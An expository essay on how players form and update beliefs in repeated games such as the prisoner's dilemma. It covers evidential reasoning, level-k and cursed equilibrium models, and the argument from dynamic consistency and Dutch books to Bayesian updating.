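# Learning from past play in repeated games, and what dynamic consistency requires of beliefs

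## Repeated games, beliefs about other players, and Bayes' rule

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Much of it concerns single encounters, in which each player picks a move and receives a payoff. But firms, neighbours and states usually deal with each other more than once, and each can use what the others did before to guess what they will do next. Game theorists model this as a repeated game. Unlike a single encounter, a repeated game raises the question of what a player should believe about the others after seeing them play, and how much that should change what he does.

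The game played in each round is the stage game, and the repeated game is the whole sequence of rounds. In the simplest version, described in Manea's (2016) *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, all players move at the same time in each round and then see all the moves. The record of moves so far is the history. A strategy specifies a move, or probabilities over moves, after every history that could arise, including those the player intends to prevent. *Repeated Games*, a course chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, considers a game with two moves, played twice. A strategy in this game has five entries, one for the first round and one for each of the four histories that could follow it, so a player has 32 possible strategies without randomizing. With a third round, a strategy has 21 entries, and there are more than two million strategies. A belief about an opponent's strategy therefore covers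 a great many possibilities, though in practice people consider only a handful.

Players care about the total of their payoffs, with later ones counting for less. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on a payoff one round away; a payoff two rounds away gets δ², and so on. A payoff of 1 in every round forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 2 when δ is 0.5 and 10 when δ is 0.9. The discount factor can represent patience or the chance that there will be another round. Experimenters rely on the second interpretation. In the laboratory studies surveyed in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a random draw after each round decides whether the game continues, and the subjects know the odds.

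### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard stage game for this subject is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Evidential Equilibria* (2015), which studies people who treat their own choice as a clue to other people's choices. The player's payoff is listed first, followed by the opponent's.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
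|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player defects** | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

A best reply is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what he believes about the others. If the two players meet only once, defection is the best reply to every belief, since it yields 10 rather than 8 if the other player cooperates and 4 rather than 0 if the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 8.

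Notice how little a belief matters here. Whether the player takes his opponent for a saint or a crook, he defects.

### One player, two possible opponents

Repetition makes a player's belief about his opponent matter, as a small example shows. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021) reduce the player's doubts to two possibilities. The opponent either plays grim trigger, which means he cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, or always defects. Let p be the probability the player gives to grim trigger before the first move. This is his prior, the belief he holds before seeing any evidence.

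The player is weighing two plans. He could cooperate first and afterwards copy whatever the opponent did in the round before (game theorists call this tit-for-tat). Or he could always defect. With δ = 0.5 the discounted totals are these:

| | Against grim trigger | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate first, then copy** | 8 + 4 + 2 + … = 16 | 0 + 2 + 1 + … = 4 |
| **Always defect** | 10 + 2 + 1 + … = 14 | 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 |

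Weighting the columns by p and 1 − p gives 4 + 12p for the first plan and 8 + 6p for the second, so cooperating is better when p is above 2/3. If δ rises to 0.9, the four totals become 80 and 36 for the first plan and 46 and 40 for the second. The first plan then earns 36 + 44p and the second 40 + 6p, and the threshold drops to 2/19, or about 0.1. For these payoffs, the threshold is 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). This reaches 1 at δ = 1/3, so a player with a lower δ should defect even if he is sure that he faces grim trigger.

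When δ is above 1/3, no third plan beats both. If the player defects in the first round, either opponent will defect in every later round, so he does best to defect too. If he cooperates, he learns which opponent he faces, and the copying plan is then best against either one.

A player who cooperates in every round makes no use of what he learns about his opponent. Against the defector he gets 0 forever, so with δ = 0.9 he needs p above 20/37, a little over one half, before cooperating beats always defecting. The copying player needs p above only about one in ten, entirely because he can stop cooperating after one bad round.

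Bayes' rule revises the prior by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis about the opponent by the probability it assigned to the move just observed, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, grim trigger cooperates on the first move with probability 1 and the defector with probability 0, so for any p strictly between 0 and 1, a cooperative move raises p to 1 and a defection lowers it to 0. Vespa and colleagues point out that, under grim trigger, any mismatch between the players' plans is over in one round.

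Suppose instead that the second opponent cooperates by chance in one round out of five, and that the prior probability of grim trigger is one half. After one cooperative move, Bayes' rule raises that probability to ½ ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/5), which is 5/6. After two, it is 25/26. A single defection still lowers it to 0 if the player holding this belief has not yet defected, because a grim trigger player never defects first.

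Here the player updates his probability for a whole strategy. If he only tallied moves, he would see a grim trigger opponent cooperate ten times out of ten and expect cooperation to continue, even after he himself defected. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) describes the general difficulty that a player can estimate his opponent's strategy from past play, but the opponent may be adapting at the same time.

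A player is dynamically consistent if, once information arrives, he does what he had planned to do in that event. The copying player with δ = 0.5 meets this condition, because neither cooperation nor defection by the other player gives him a reason to change his plan. He planned to keep cooperating if he saw cooperation. Seeing it makes him sure that he faces grim trigger, so continuing to cooperate is worth 16 and defecting is worth 14. He planned to defect if he saw a defection, and in that case defecting is worth 8, while cooperating once more before giving up is worth 4.

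### What a move does

In a repeated game, a move yields information as well as a payoff, and the amount of information can depend on the move. The two opponents above reveal their strategies in the first round whatever the player does. But suppose the player is sure his opponent will start by cooperating, and doesn't know whether he faces grim trigger or someone who always cooperates. He will never find out by cooperating, since both opponents respond to it in the same way forever. He can only distinguish them by defecting, which is risky. With δ = 0.9, a player who always cooperates earns 80, while one who always defects earns 100 against the unconditional cooperator and 46 against grim trigger. Defecting has the higher expected payoff if the probability of grim trigger is below about 0.37.

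A move also changes what the opponent will believe. If both players are in the position of the example, each unsure whether the other is a grim trigger player or a defector, then the opponent of a player who cooperates on the first move learns that this player is a grim trigger player.

The effect can be strong enough to overturn an equilibrium. If everybody knows which round is the last, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels, however long the game. Both players defect in the last round because nothing follows it, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, discuss a solution that several economists had proposed a few years earlier. Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "irrational", a person who would carry out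 a threat that costs him money. An ordinary player then has a reason to act like such a person, because he gains from keeping the other in doubt, and cooperation can survive for most of a long game.

### The folk theorem

With no known last round, the opposite problem arises, because there can be very many equilibria. If the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the stage game can produce is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the others could hold him down to. So even if we know that patient players are in an equilibrium, we know very little about what they will do.

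This is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, nobody can hold a player below 4, since he can always defect. Cooperating forever, for 8 each, is an equilibrium outcome when δ is at least 1/3, and defecting forever is one at any δ. Unequal outcomes can also be equilibrium outcomes. If one player defects in two rounds out of every five while the other always cooperates, very patient players will average about 8.8 and 4.8. The second player still gets more than the 4 he would get if the arrangement broke down, which is all the theorem requires. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, everyone keeps to the pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold him from then on to the lowest payoff they can force on him.

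The threat of future punishment deters only players who are patient enough. Aumann (2005), in his Nobel lecture *War and Peace*, gives an example in which a player can grab 90 extra today but loses 10 in every later year. If a dollar next year is worth less than 90 cents today, all the later losses together are worth less than 90 today, so the threat does not deter the player.

Aumann's example has a second difficulty. The punisher also hurts himself, so his threat is a plan he will not want to follow when the time comes. Game theorists therefore often require subgame perfection, which is stronger than Nash equilibrium because the strategies must remain an equilibrium after every history. The folk theorem largely holds under this requirement, with punishments that last only for a while and a rule that anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this version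 for two players at any sufficiently high discount factor, and for larger groups under an extra condition on the range of payoffs. The difficulty does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the stage game and each side punishes willingly.

Theory therefore leaves the choice of equilibrium open (the economist Jean Tirole called it "an embarrassment of riches"), and one has to look at what people do. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma. By the seventh repeated game, about 14 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round where no equilibrium supports cooperation, against about 49 per cent where one does. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but about half the subjects did not cooperate in the first round even where an equilibrium supports it. The threshold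 from the two-opponent example predicts cooperation better. When Vespa and colleagues re-analysed part of the same data, cooperation was low throughout if a player needed p above one half, and rose steadily as the threshold fell below one half. This suggests little cooperation in the game above at δ = 0.5 and a lot at δ = 0.9, although cooperation is an equilibrium in both.

Vespa and colleagues also tested the idea directly. In their game, cooperation succeeds only if everyone in the group cooperates. Going from two players to four with the same payoffs therefore raises the probability of cooperation that a player must assign to each of the others, from 0.33 to 0.69, for cooperating to be worthwhile. The theory predicted the direction in which cooperation would change for four comparisons in their design, and it was right in all four, although it predicted whether groups kept cooperating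 better than it predicted first moves. The result I find most telling, and my main reason for taking beliefs seriously, came from letting subjects chat before play.

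## Why belief rules for one-shot games fail when the game is repeated

If beliefs about the other player matter this much in a repeated game, a theory of repeated play has to explain where they come from. Game theorists have several rules for forming beliefs, but most come from the study of games that strangers play once, with no record to go on. A static belief rule of this kind fixes what a player expects of the others, regardless of what they did before. The three rules below each explain some laboratory behaviour that Nash equilibrium does not, but all three fail when the same players meet again.

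### Expecting others to choose alike

People who cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma put the chance that the other player will cooperate at between 0.6 and 0.7, and people who defect put the chance that the other will defect in the same range. In *Evidential Equilibria*, the economists Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami build a theory on this pattern. The 2013 working-paper version also cites an older experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "REPENT". Students who agreed guessed that 63.5 per cent of their peers would agree too, while those who refused guessed that only 23.3 per cent would agree.

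Al-Nowaihi and Dhami describe such beliefs with a social projection function, which maps a player's own choice to the choice he expects of others. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a strategy is a probability p of cooperating, and the function maps p to the probability that the other player cooperates. If the function is constant, the player expects the same of others whatever he does. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami call this causal reasoning, and game theory usually assumes it. If the function varies with p, the player uses evidential reasoning. He treats his own choice as evidence of what like-minded people will choose, without thinking that it causes their choices. The simplest case is the identity function, under which he expects the other player to do exactly what he does.

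An evidential equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy earns its player the most, given the beliefs that his own projection function attaches to it. Those beliefs may be false. If every player's beliefs are true, the equilibrium is a consistent evidential equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a consistent evidential equilibrium among players with suitable constant projection functions.

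With the payoffs used earlier, a player who cooperates with probability p against someone who cooperates with probability q expects

4 + 6q − 4p + 2pq.

For any fixed q, a player's expected payoff falls as p rises, so a causal reasoner defects. Under the identity function, q equals p and the expected payoff becomes 4 + 2p + 2p², which rises from 4 when he defects to 8 when he cooperates. He therefore cooperates, without considering the 10 he would get by defecting against a cooperator. If both players reason this way, their beliefs about each other are correct. If the other player is a causal reasoner, that player defects and the cooperator gets 0. This outcome is still an evidential equilibrium, but not a consistent one.

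### Level-k reasoning and cursed equilibrium

Level-k reasoning starts from an imaginary level-0 player who moves at random without thinking about the others. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In a game where many people each name a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins, level 0 averages 50, so level 1 names about 33 and level 2 about 22. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects, because defection is the best reply to any move.

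Cursed equilibrium, which Eyster and Rabin proposed in 2005, applies to games where players have different information. A cursed player knows how often the others make each move but overlooks how those moves depend on what the others know. Cohen and Li illustrate it with a trading game in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022). There are three equally likely states, and a trade happens only if both players accept. The trade transfers 3 from the second player to the first in state 1, 1 from the second to the first in state 2, and 3 from the first to the second in state 3. The first player knows only whether the state is 3, and the second knows only whether it is 1.

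The first player accepts unless the state is 3. Suppose the second player learns that the state is not 1. He should infer that if the first player accepts, the state must be 2, where he himself loses 1. A cursed player instead treats the first player's acceptance as a coin toss unrelated to the state. He therefore expects to lose 1 with probability 1/4, gain 3 with probability 1/4, and otherwise not trade, for an average gain of 0.5. So he accepts, but the trade happens only in state 2, where he loses.

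### No place for a history

In a repeated game against someone who always defects, the cooperator with the identity function cooperates in the first round, expects 8 and gets 0. His projection function depends only on his own choice, so it gives the same output in the second round. With δ = 0.9, he values the rest of the game at 80 before the first round and still does after the hundredth, having earned nothing. The level-1 player in the number contest likewise expects an average of 50 next time, even after seeing an average of 20. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, point out the same defect in an existing version of level-k for games with several moves, where the player never revises his belief, whatever he observes.

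Cursed equilibrium fails too. Cohen and Li let the two traders move in turn, so the second sees the first accept before he answers. He should now find it easy to conclude that the state is not 3. But cursed equilibrium treats players as choosing complete strategies at the outset, and those strategies and their payoffs are the same in both versions of the game. It therefore predicts that the second player accepts and loses, as before. Eyster and Rabin thought that people would be less cursed in such games. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) notes that cursed equilibrium reduces to Nash equilibrium when everyone knows all the payoffs, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

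Experiments show that people respond to past play. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, and each would earn more by paying nothing. Contributions start high and then decay. Projection can explain the first round, but a rule that yields the same belief every time cannot explain the decay. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami conjecture that a good account of the repeated game must also include people's willingness to retaliate.

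The projection function still fails if it is applied to whole strategies for the repeated game, because a player may see a move to which he gave probability zero. A player who chooses tit for tat would expect tit for tat from his opponent, and tit for tat never defects in the first round. If the opponent does defect in that round, Bayes' rule cannot revise the player's belief because it would have to divide by zero. Repetition also creates a second link between the players' choices. A player's cooperation today may be evidence that his opponent is cooperating today, and it may also cause his opponent to cooperate tomorrow. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami warn against confusing these two links.

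### Plans that do not survive the news

Under the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, if a person would choose an option on learning that an event has happened, and would choose the same option on learning that it has not, then he should choose that option even when he does not know whether the event has happened.

Shafir and Tversky tested this in 1992 with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. According to *Evidential Equilibria*, players defected in 63 per cent of games when they did not know the opponent's move, 97 per cent when they learned that he had defected, and 84 per cent when they learned that he had cooperated. If the same people produced all three figures, at least 81 per cent would defect whichever move they learned of, and at least 18 per cent would do so but cooperate when they did not know the move. Four later studies replicated the result.

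The identity function explains why. A player who does not know the other's move compares 8 with 4 and cooperates. Once he knows it, his own choice is no longer evidence about what the other did, and he defects whichever move the other made. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami use the 84 per cent figure as evidence against rival explanations of cooperation. If people cooperated out of altruism, fairness or team spirit, they should defect less on hearing that the other player cooperated, but players in fact defected more.

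Al-Nowaihi and Dhami nevertheless regard evidential reasoning as a useful habit, not as valid inference. Their example is the Calvinist who believes that God has already decided whom to save, and who works hard because hard work is a sign of having been chosen. He would take life easier if he knew he was saved, and also if he knew he was not, so by the sure-thing principle he should take life easier now. An evidential reasoner can reply that the principle holds only if the choice does not change the probability of the event. Hard work does not cause salvation, but it does change how likely he should think it is. The disagreement is about whether the principle requires only that the choice have no causal effect on the event, or also that it provide no evidence about it.

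Whichever side is right, such a player is dynamically inconsistent, because he plans to cooperate whatever the news turns out to be and then defects once he hears it, whatever it is. This usually doesn't show in a one-shot game, where the news comes too late to act on, but in a repeated game he gets news after every round and can act on it in the next.

A player in a two-round game might expect his opponent to choose as he does until he has a record of the opponent's play, and then go by the record. At the start he plans to cooperate in both rounds and expects 8 each time. The opponent cooperates in the first round, as expected. Going by that record, the player now expects cooperation in the second round whatever he does himself. Defecting would then earn him 10 instead of 8, so he defects, although nothing has surprised him. A player who updates by Bayes' rule avoids reversals of this kind,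 under conditions that a theorem about plans states exactly.

### One parameter for every outcome

People differ in how like-minded they think others are, so a projection function for general use needs some adjustable part. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami provide one in their model of an oligopoly, a market with a few firms. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In equilibrium firm i produces qᵢ* and firm j produces qⱼ*. If firm i considers a different output, it expects its rival to move as well:

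qⱼ − qⱼ* = λ(qᵢ − qᵢ*)

The number λ measures how like-minded firm i takes its rival to be. With two firms that have the same unit cost, each produces M/(3 + λ), where M is the total output at which the price would just cover that cost. If M is 120, the results are these:

| λ | Output of each firm | Total | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | Collusion, the output of a single monopolist |
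| 0 | 40 | 80 | Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game |
| −1 | 60 | 120 | Perfect competition |

If one firm has λ = −1/2 and the other has λ = 0, they produce 60 and 30, as though the first had moved first and the second had followed. Conversely, Al-Nowaihi and Dhami prove that for any positive outputs that do not push the price below the lowest cost among the firms, some choice of λ for each firm makes those outputs a consistent evidential equilibrium.

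The firms cannot learn λ from playing this equilibrium either. Each firm's belief about the other's output is correct, and λ describes the response to a departure that never happens. Even a thousand rounds of producing 40 each would give them no evidence about λ.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami defend λ as a compact way to describe people who vary. They cite experiments such as one by Bosch-Domènech and Vriend, in which pairs of firms chose outputs for 22 rounds. In the last two rounds of the easiest version, about 39 per cent of the outputs matched the monopoly level and 33 per cent the Nash level. In the hardest version, about 61 per cent matched none of the standard predictions. A spread of values of λ is consistent with these results, but it would be consistent with almost any others. The same problem arises when two players must divide a cake, because every division that gives both something is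 a consistent evidential equilibrium for some pair of projection functions. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami concede that their general notion "appears too general". They keep the identity function for symmetric games and, for two other games, borrow axioms from bargaining theory to narrow the choice. They think the framework would extend naturally to dynamic games but leave that for later because they lack the evidence to support it.

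### Level-k with updating

Levin and Zhang repair level-k by making the player unsure how his opponent reasons. He thinks the opponent is naive with probability w and otherwise reasons as he does. In their applications, a naive player moves at random. The model reduces to level-1 reasoning at w = 1 and to Nash equilibrium at w = 0. In games with several moves, the player updates w by Bayes' rule as he watches the opponent, and at every point he makes the best choice given his current belief.

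One test case is the centipede game, in which two players alternate for up to six turns over a pot of money that starts at $5. On each turn, a player can either stop the game and keep 80 per cent of the pot, leaving the rest to the other player, or pass, which doubles the pot. Reasoning backwards from the last turn, the first player should stop at once, but when students played each other, only 3 per cent did.

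Suppose the pot is x and the opponent will stop at his next turn unless he is naive. Stopping now is worth 0.8x to the player. Passing gives him 0.4x if the opponent then stops, and 3.2x if the opponent passes and the player stops at his own next turn. Since a naive opponent passes half the time, passing is better if the probability that the opponent is naive exceeds 2/7. A level-1 player who moves first is certain that his opponent is naive, so he passes every time.

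Levin and Zhang's first player may start with a belief of w = 1/2 that the opponent is naive, but each pass by the opponent lowers that belief. If sophisticated opponents always passed, it would fall to 1/3 after one pass and 1/5 after two, and the first player would stop at the fifth turn. A sophisticated opponent who foresees this wants to stop at the fourth. But if sophisticated opponents always stopped there, a pass would show that the opponent was naive, so a sophisticated opponent could gain by passing. In equilibrium, a sophisticated opponent stops at the fourth turn with probability 0.375, so the first player's belief after a pass there is 2/7.

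This model fits the students best with w = 0.35, and it fits them more closely than any single level does. The best value was 0 for chess players who faced each other in the same study, and 0.5 for chess players in a different experiment by Levitt and colleagues. Levin and Zhang attribute these differences to different beliefs about opponents, but they could equally reflect other differences between the experiments. A mixture of three levels fits the student pairs and the Levitt data better than this model does, though it has more free parameters.

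Levin and Zhang also acknowledge that their model cannot explain departures from theory in games with a dominant strategy. It therefore predicts defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and repeating the game a known number of times does not change that prediction. A naive opponent moves at random whatever he has seen, so there is nothing to gain by cooperating with him, and with a sophisticated opponent cooperation still unravels from the last round. Other economists have explained cooperation by a small chance that the opponent is an "irrational" type who plays tit for tat, and so rewards cooperation. Levin and Zhang object that this approach needs a different irrational type for each game. Their own random player is the same in every game, but he cannot sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

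### Two versions of cursed equilibrium for several moves

Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, let a player partly neglect the link between what others know and what they do, to a degree χ between 0 and 1. After every stage he updates as follows:

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × the belief Bayes' rule would give

At χ = 0 he follows Bayes' rule, and at χ = 1 he never learns. For values in between, he never rules out anything he once thought possible. The player in the earlier example gives probability 1/2 to grim trigger and then sees his opponent defect in the first round. Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0, but with χ = 1/2 it falls only to 1/4.

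Cursed sequential equilibrium accounts for a puzzle from an experiment by Brandts and Holt, in which a sender who knows his own type sends a message to a receiver. Standard theory predicts the same behaviour in two versions of the game, but in the later rounds one type of sender chose one message 97 per cent of the time in the first version and the other message every time in the second. This switch makes sense if the senders expected receivers to draw no conclusion from the message, and cursed sequential equilibrium predicts it when χ is above 2/3.

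Slow updating can make a listener respond to a repeated announcement that contains no new information. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *A Comparison of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium and Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, give the example of a broadcaster who always tells the truth. A state is good or bad with equal odds, and he announces twice that it is good. The first announcement should make the listener certain, but with χ = 1/2 the listener's belief rises to only 0.75 after the first announcement and then to 0.875 after the second.

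In Cohen and Li's sequential cursed equilibrium, players instead draw the right conclusions from moves they have seen and make mistakes only about moves they have not seen, either because those moves are simultaneous or because they lie in the future. When the traders move in turn, the second player sees the first accept, infers that the state is 2 and declines, but when they move at the same time, he trades and loses.

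Cohen and Li cite a voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa, in which subjects had to think about what it would mean for their vote to be decisive. Without feedback, 22 per cent voted strategically, and after 40 rounds of feedback 50 per cent did. When subjects voted in sequence, so that nobody had to reason about hypothetical events, the figure was 76 per cent. After 90 rounds of sequential voting, subjects switched to voting simultaneously, and the share voting strategically fell by about 54 percentage points. They had evidently learned little from sequential voting that helped them when they voted simultaneously.

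A player can draw correct inferences from what he has seen and still make plans that he later abandons. Cohen and Li show this with an example named after Groucho Marx, who is considering joining a club. With probability 1/3, membership is worth −2 to him and the club would accept him; with probability 2/3, membership is worth 2 and the club would reject him. Groucho knows that he has a one in three chance of getting in, but he overlooks the connection between acceptance and the club's quality. He therefore calculates an expected payoff of 2/9 and applies, planning to stay if accepted. When the club accepts him, he correctly infers that membership is worth −2 and resigns at a loss. To avoid this loss, he needed to work out before applying what an acceptance would imply about the club. Cohen and Li acknowledge that under their theory he would also apply to a second club of the same kind, because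 the theory does not let him learn from his mistake.

The two theories can predict opposite behaviour in the same situation. Fong and colleagues describe a crisis in which player 1 is strong or weak with equal odds and can threaten player 2, who then either concedes and gets −1 or escalates. If he escalates, a strong player 1 attacks and player 2 gets −2, while a weak one backs down and player 2 gets 1. With χ = 1, player 2 learns nothing from the threat, so he values escalation at −0.5 and escalates. Weak opponents foresee this and do not threaten, so every threat he meets comes from a strong one and he gets −2. In Cohen and Li's version, he draws the correct inference from the threat and concedes half the time, and weak opponents sometimes bluff.

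Cursed sequential equilibrium and Cohen and Li's model also differ on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs. Cursed sequential equilibrium concerns private information, which this game lacks, so it leaves the folk theorem's many equilibria unchanged. Cohen and Li's players can also overlook how an opponent's later moves depend on their own present move. In the extreme case, grim trigger's threat would have no effect, because a player would expect cooperation in the next round whether or not he defected now, and he would defect however patient he was. The data that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled are evidence against this extreme, since people cooperated far more often where an equilibrium supports cooperation than where none does. A player who only partly overlooked the dependence would see some of the threat, and would need a higher δ before cooperation seemed worthwhile.

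## Dynamic consistency and the case for Bayesian updating

The player in the two-round game planned to cooperate twice, saw just what he expected in the first round, and then defected. A player who maximises expected payoff can rule out such reversals only by updating his beliefs with Bayes' rule, starting from the probabilities he used when he made the plan. The proof is short, but its premises are more disputed, as is the claim that a player who breaks the rule can lose money for certain.

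### Plans that differ in one event

Suppose a player may learn that some event E has happened, for example that his opponent cooperated in the first round. Write fEh for the plan that gives whatever f gives if E happens and whatever h gives if it does not. The plans fEh and gEh then differ only if E happens. The player is dynamically consistent if, for every such pair, he likes fEh at least as much as gEh beforehand exactly when he does after learning E.

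Consequentialism is a separate requirement. Once E has happened, the player must be indifferent between two plans that give the same payoffs wherever E holds, whatever they would have given had E not happened.

Many definitions combine the two requirements. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026), for example, relates the ranking of fEh and gEh beforehand to the ranking of f and g afterwards, which no longer involves h.

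Economists usually treat a series of choices as a single choice of a complete plan, as game theorists do when they speak of choosing a strategy. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that this takes dynamic consistency for granted. A strategy predicts what a player will do in round ten only if he will still want to do it in round ten. Siniscalchi (2011) notes that Bayesian updating guarantees consistency if the person's attitude to risk stays the same. A player who becomes more risk-averse after the first round may drop his plan even if he has updated his beliefs correctly. In what follows, payoffs are in units of utility, and the player values them in the same way throughout.

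### From consistent plans to Bayes' rule

A state is a full description of everything the player is unsure about, here the opponent's type and his first move. Let p(x) be the probability the player gives to state x beforehand, and q(x) the probability he gives it after learning E. Take two states x and y inside E, both with positive probability, and consider a bet that pays 1 in x, costs p(x)/p(y) in y, and pays nothing in any other state. Beforehand the bet is worth

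p(x) × 1 − p(y) × p(x)/p(y) = 0,

so the player is indifferent between taking it and doing nothing. Taking it and doing nothing differ only inside E. If he is dynamically consistent, he must therefore still be indifferent after learning E, which means that q(x) − q(y) × p(x)/p(y) is also 0, or

q(x)/q(y) = p(x)/p(y).

The news leaves his odds between x and y unchanged, and the same goes for every pair of states in E. Consequentialism adds that he gives no weight to states outside E, since otherwise he would care what a plan pays there. The probabilities inside E must then add up to 1, and only one set of numbers has the right ratios and the right sum:

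q(x) = p(x)/p(E).

When a state consists of a type and a move, p(x) is the prior probability of the type times the probability that this type makes the move, so the formula is Bayes' rule. The formula requires p(E) to be positive. If p(E) is zero, the player's earlier ranking did not depend on anything inside E, so it does not constrain what he should believe there.

Conversely, if a player updates by Bayes' rule, the difference in value between fEh and gEh before the player learns E is p(E) times the difference afterwards, so the two differences always have the same sign.

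### Weaker starting points

This proof assumes that the player maximises expected utility. Savage derived expected utility from axioms about choice, and most rival theories give up one of these, the sure-thing principle. *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) drops that axiom too. As Wang (2003) summarises its theorem, a dynamically consistent person who satisfies all of Savage's other axioms must still use a Bayesian updating rule. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, says more loosely that a consistent person whose one-off decisions rest on beliefs must be a Bayesian.

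Leaving out the sure-thing principle gains so little because dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply it. Suppose a player prefers fEh (f if E occurs, h otherwise) to gEh. By dynamic consistency, he still prefers fEh after learning E. By consequentialism, he then also prefers fEk to gEk for any other plan k, since h and k no longer matter. By dynamic consistency again, he prefers fEk to gEk before learning E. His ranking therefore does not depend on the part that the two plans share, which is the formal version of Savage's principle. Lapied and Toquebeuf call this result the "folk theorem" of decision theory, which is unrelated to the folk theorem of repeated games.

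*Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) derives both expected utility and Bayes' rule from axioms that include dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Economists had long relied on this link, but nobody had written out a proof for the case where all the probabilities are subjective. The theorem applies when a person learns which of several mutually exclusive events has happened, as a player does when he sees his opponent's move.

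An observer may see only a plan, not the planner's beliefs. *Bayes Contingent Plans* (Green and Park, 1994) gives a consistency condition that a plan satisfies exactly when a Bayesian with some set of probabilities and payoffs would choose it. Plans based on weighted utility, a rival to expected utility, can fail the condition. Plans based on Savage's version of minimax, which guards against the worst case, always satisfy it. A consistent plan is therefore weak evidence that the planner thought in probabilities.

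### A player who learns too little

Suppose an opponent is friendly or hostile with equal odds. A friendly opponent cooperates 80 per cent of the time and a hostile one 20 per cent. The four possible states have these probabilities:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Friendly** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Hostile** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

After one cooperative move, a Bayesian has the odds in the first column, 4 to 1, and assigns probability 0.8 to the opponent being friendly. Another player learns more slowly because he takes the square root of each likelihood before applying Bayes' rule. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are about 0.894 and 0.447, so his odds are only 2 to 1 and his probability is 0.667.

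Suppose someone offers both players a bet that takes effect only if the opponent cooperates, and then pays 1 if he is friendly and costs 3 if he is hostile. Before the opponent moves, the bet is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.1, and both players want it. Once he has cooperated, the Bayesian values it at 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and still wants it. The square-root player values it at 0.667 − 1, or about −0.33, and would now refuse it.

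A trader can make money from this change of mind. He sells the square-root player the bet for 0.05, and the player accepts because he values it at 0.1. If the opponent defects, the bet never comes into force and the player loses 0.05. If the opponent cooperates, the trader offers to cancel the bet for 0.30. The player accepts because he expects to lose more by keeping it, which brings his total loss to 0.35. He loses whatever the opponent does and whichever type the opponent is, though each deal looked good to him when he made it.

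### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one at a time and that together lose him money whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a person who posts a fair price for each bet is safe from Dutch books exactly when his prices obey the laws of probability. His theorem concerns bets made at a single moment. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to updating, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. This version is called a diachronic Dutch book because the bets are made at different times.

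Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, gives a compact construction. With the numbers above, a bettor sells the square-root player three bets today at prices the player considers fair:

- for 0.4, a bet that pays 1 if the opponent cooperates and is friendly
- for 0.4, a bet that pays 0.8 if the opponent defects
- for about 0.067, a bet that pays 0.133 if the opponent cooperates.

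The player has paid 0.867. If the opponent defects, the player gets back 0.8. If the opponent cooperates, the player collects 0.133 and then sells the bettor a bet that pays 1 if the opponent is friendly, for 0.667, his new fair price. This sale cancels the first bet, so he has again received 0.8 in total. Either way, he loses 0.067. In general, the loss is the gap between the Bayesian probability and the player's own, here 0.133, times the probability of the event that produces the gap.

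A bettor cannot guarantee a profit against a Bayesian in this way. Skyrms shows that anything the bettor can achieve by betting both before and after the news, he could also achieve by betting only before it, and de Finetti's theorem rules out a guaranteed profit from those bets.

Weinstein proves that if a player always gives positive probability to every sequence of observations that can still happen, then being Bayesian, being dynamically consistent and being safe from Dutch books are equivalent. Betting for money also gives a way to measure how inconsistent a player is, which the definition of dynamic consistency does not.

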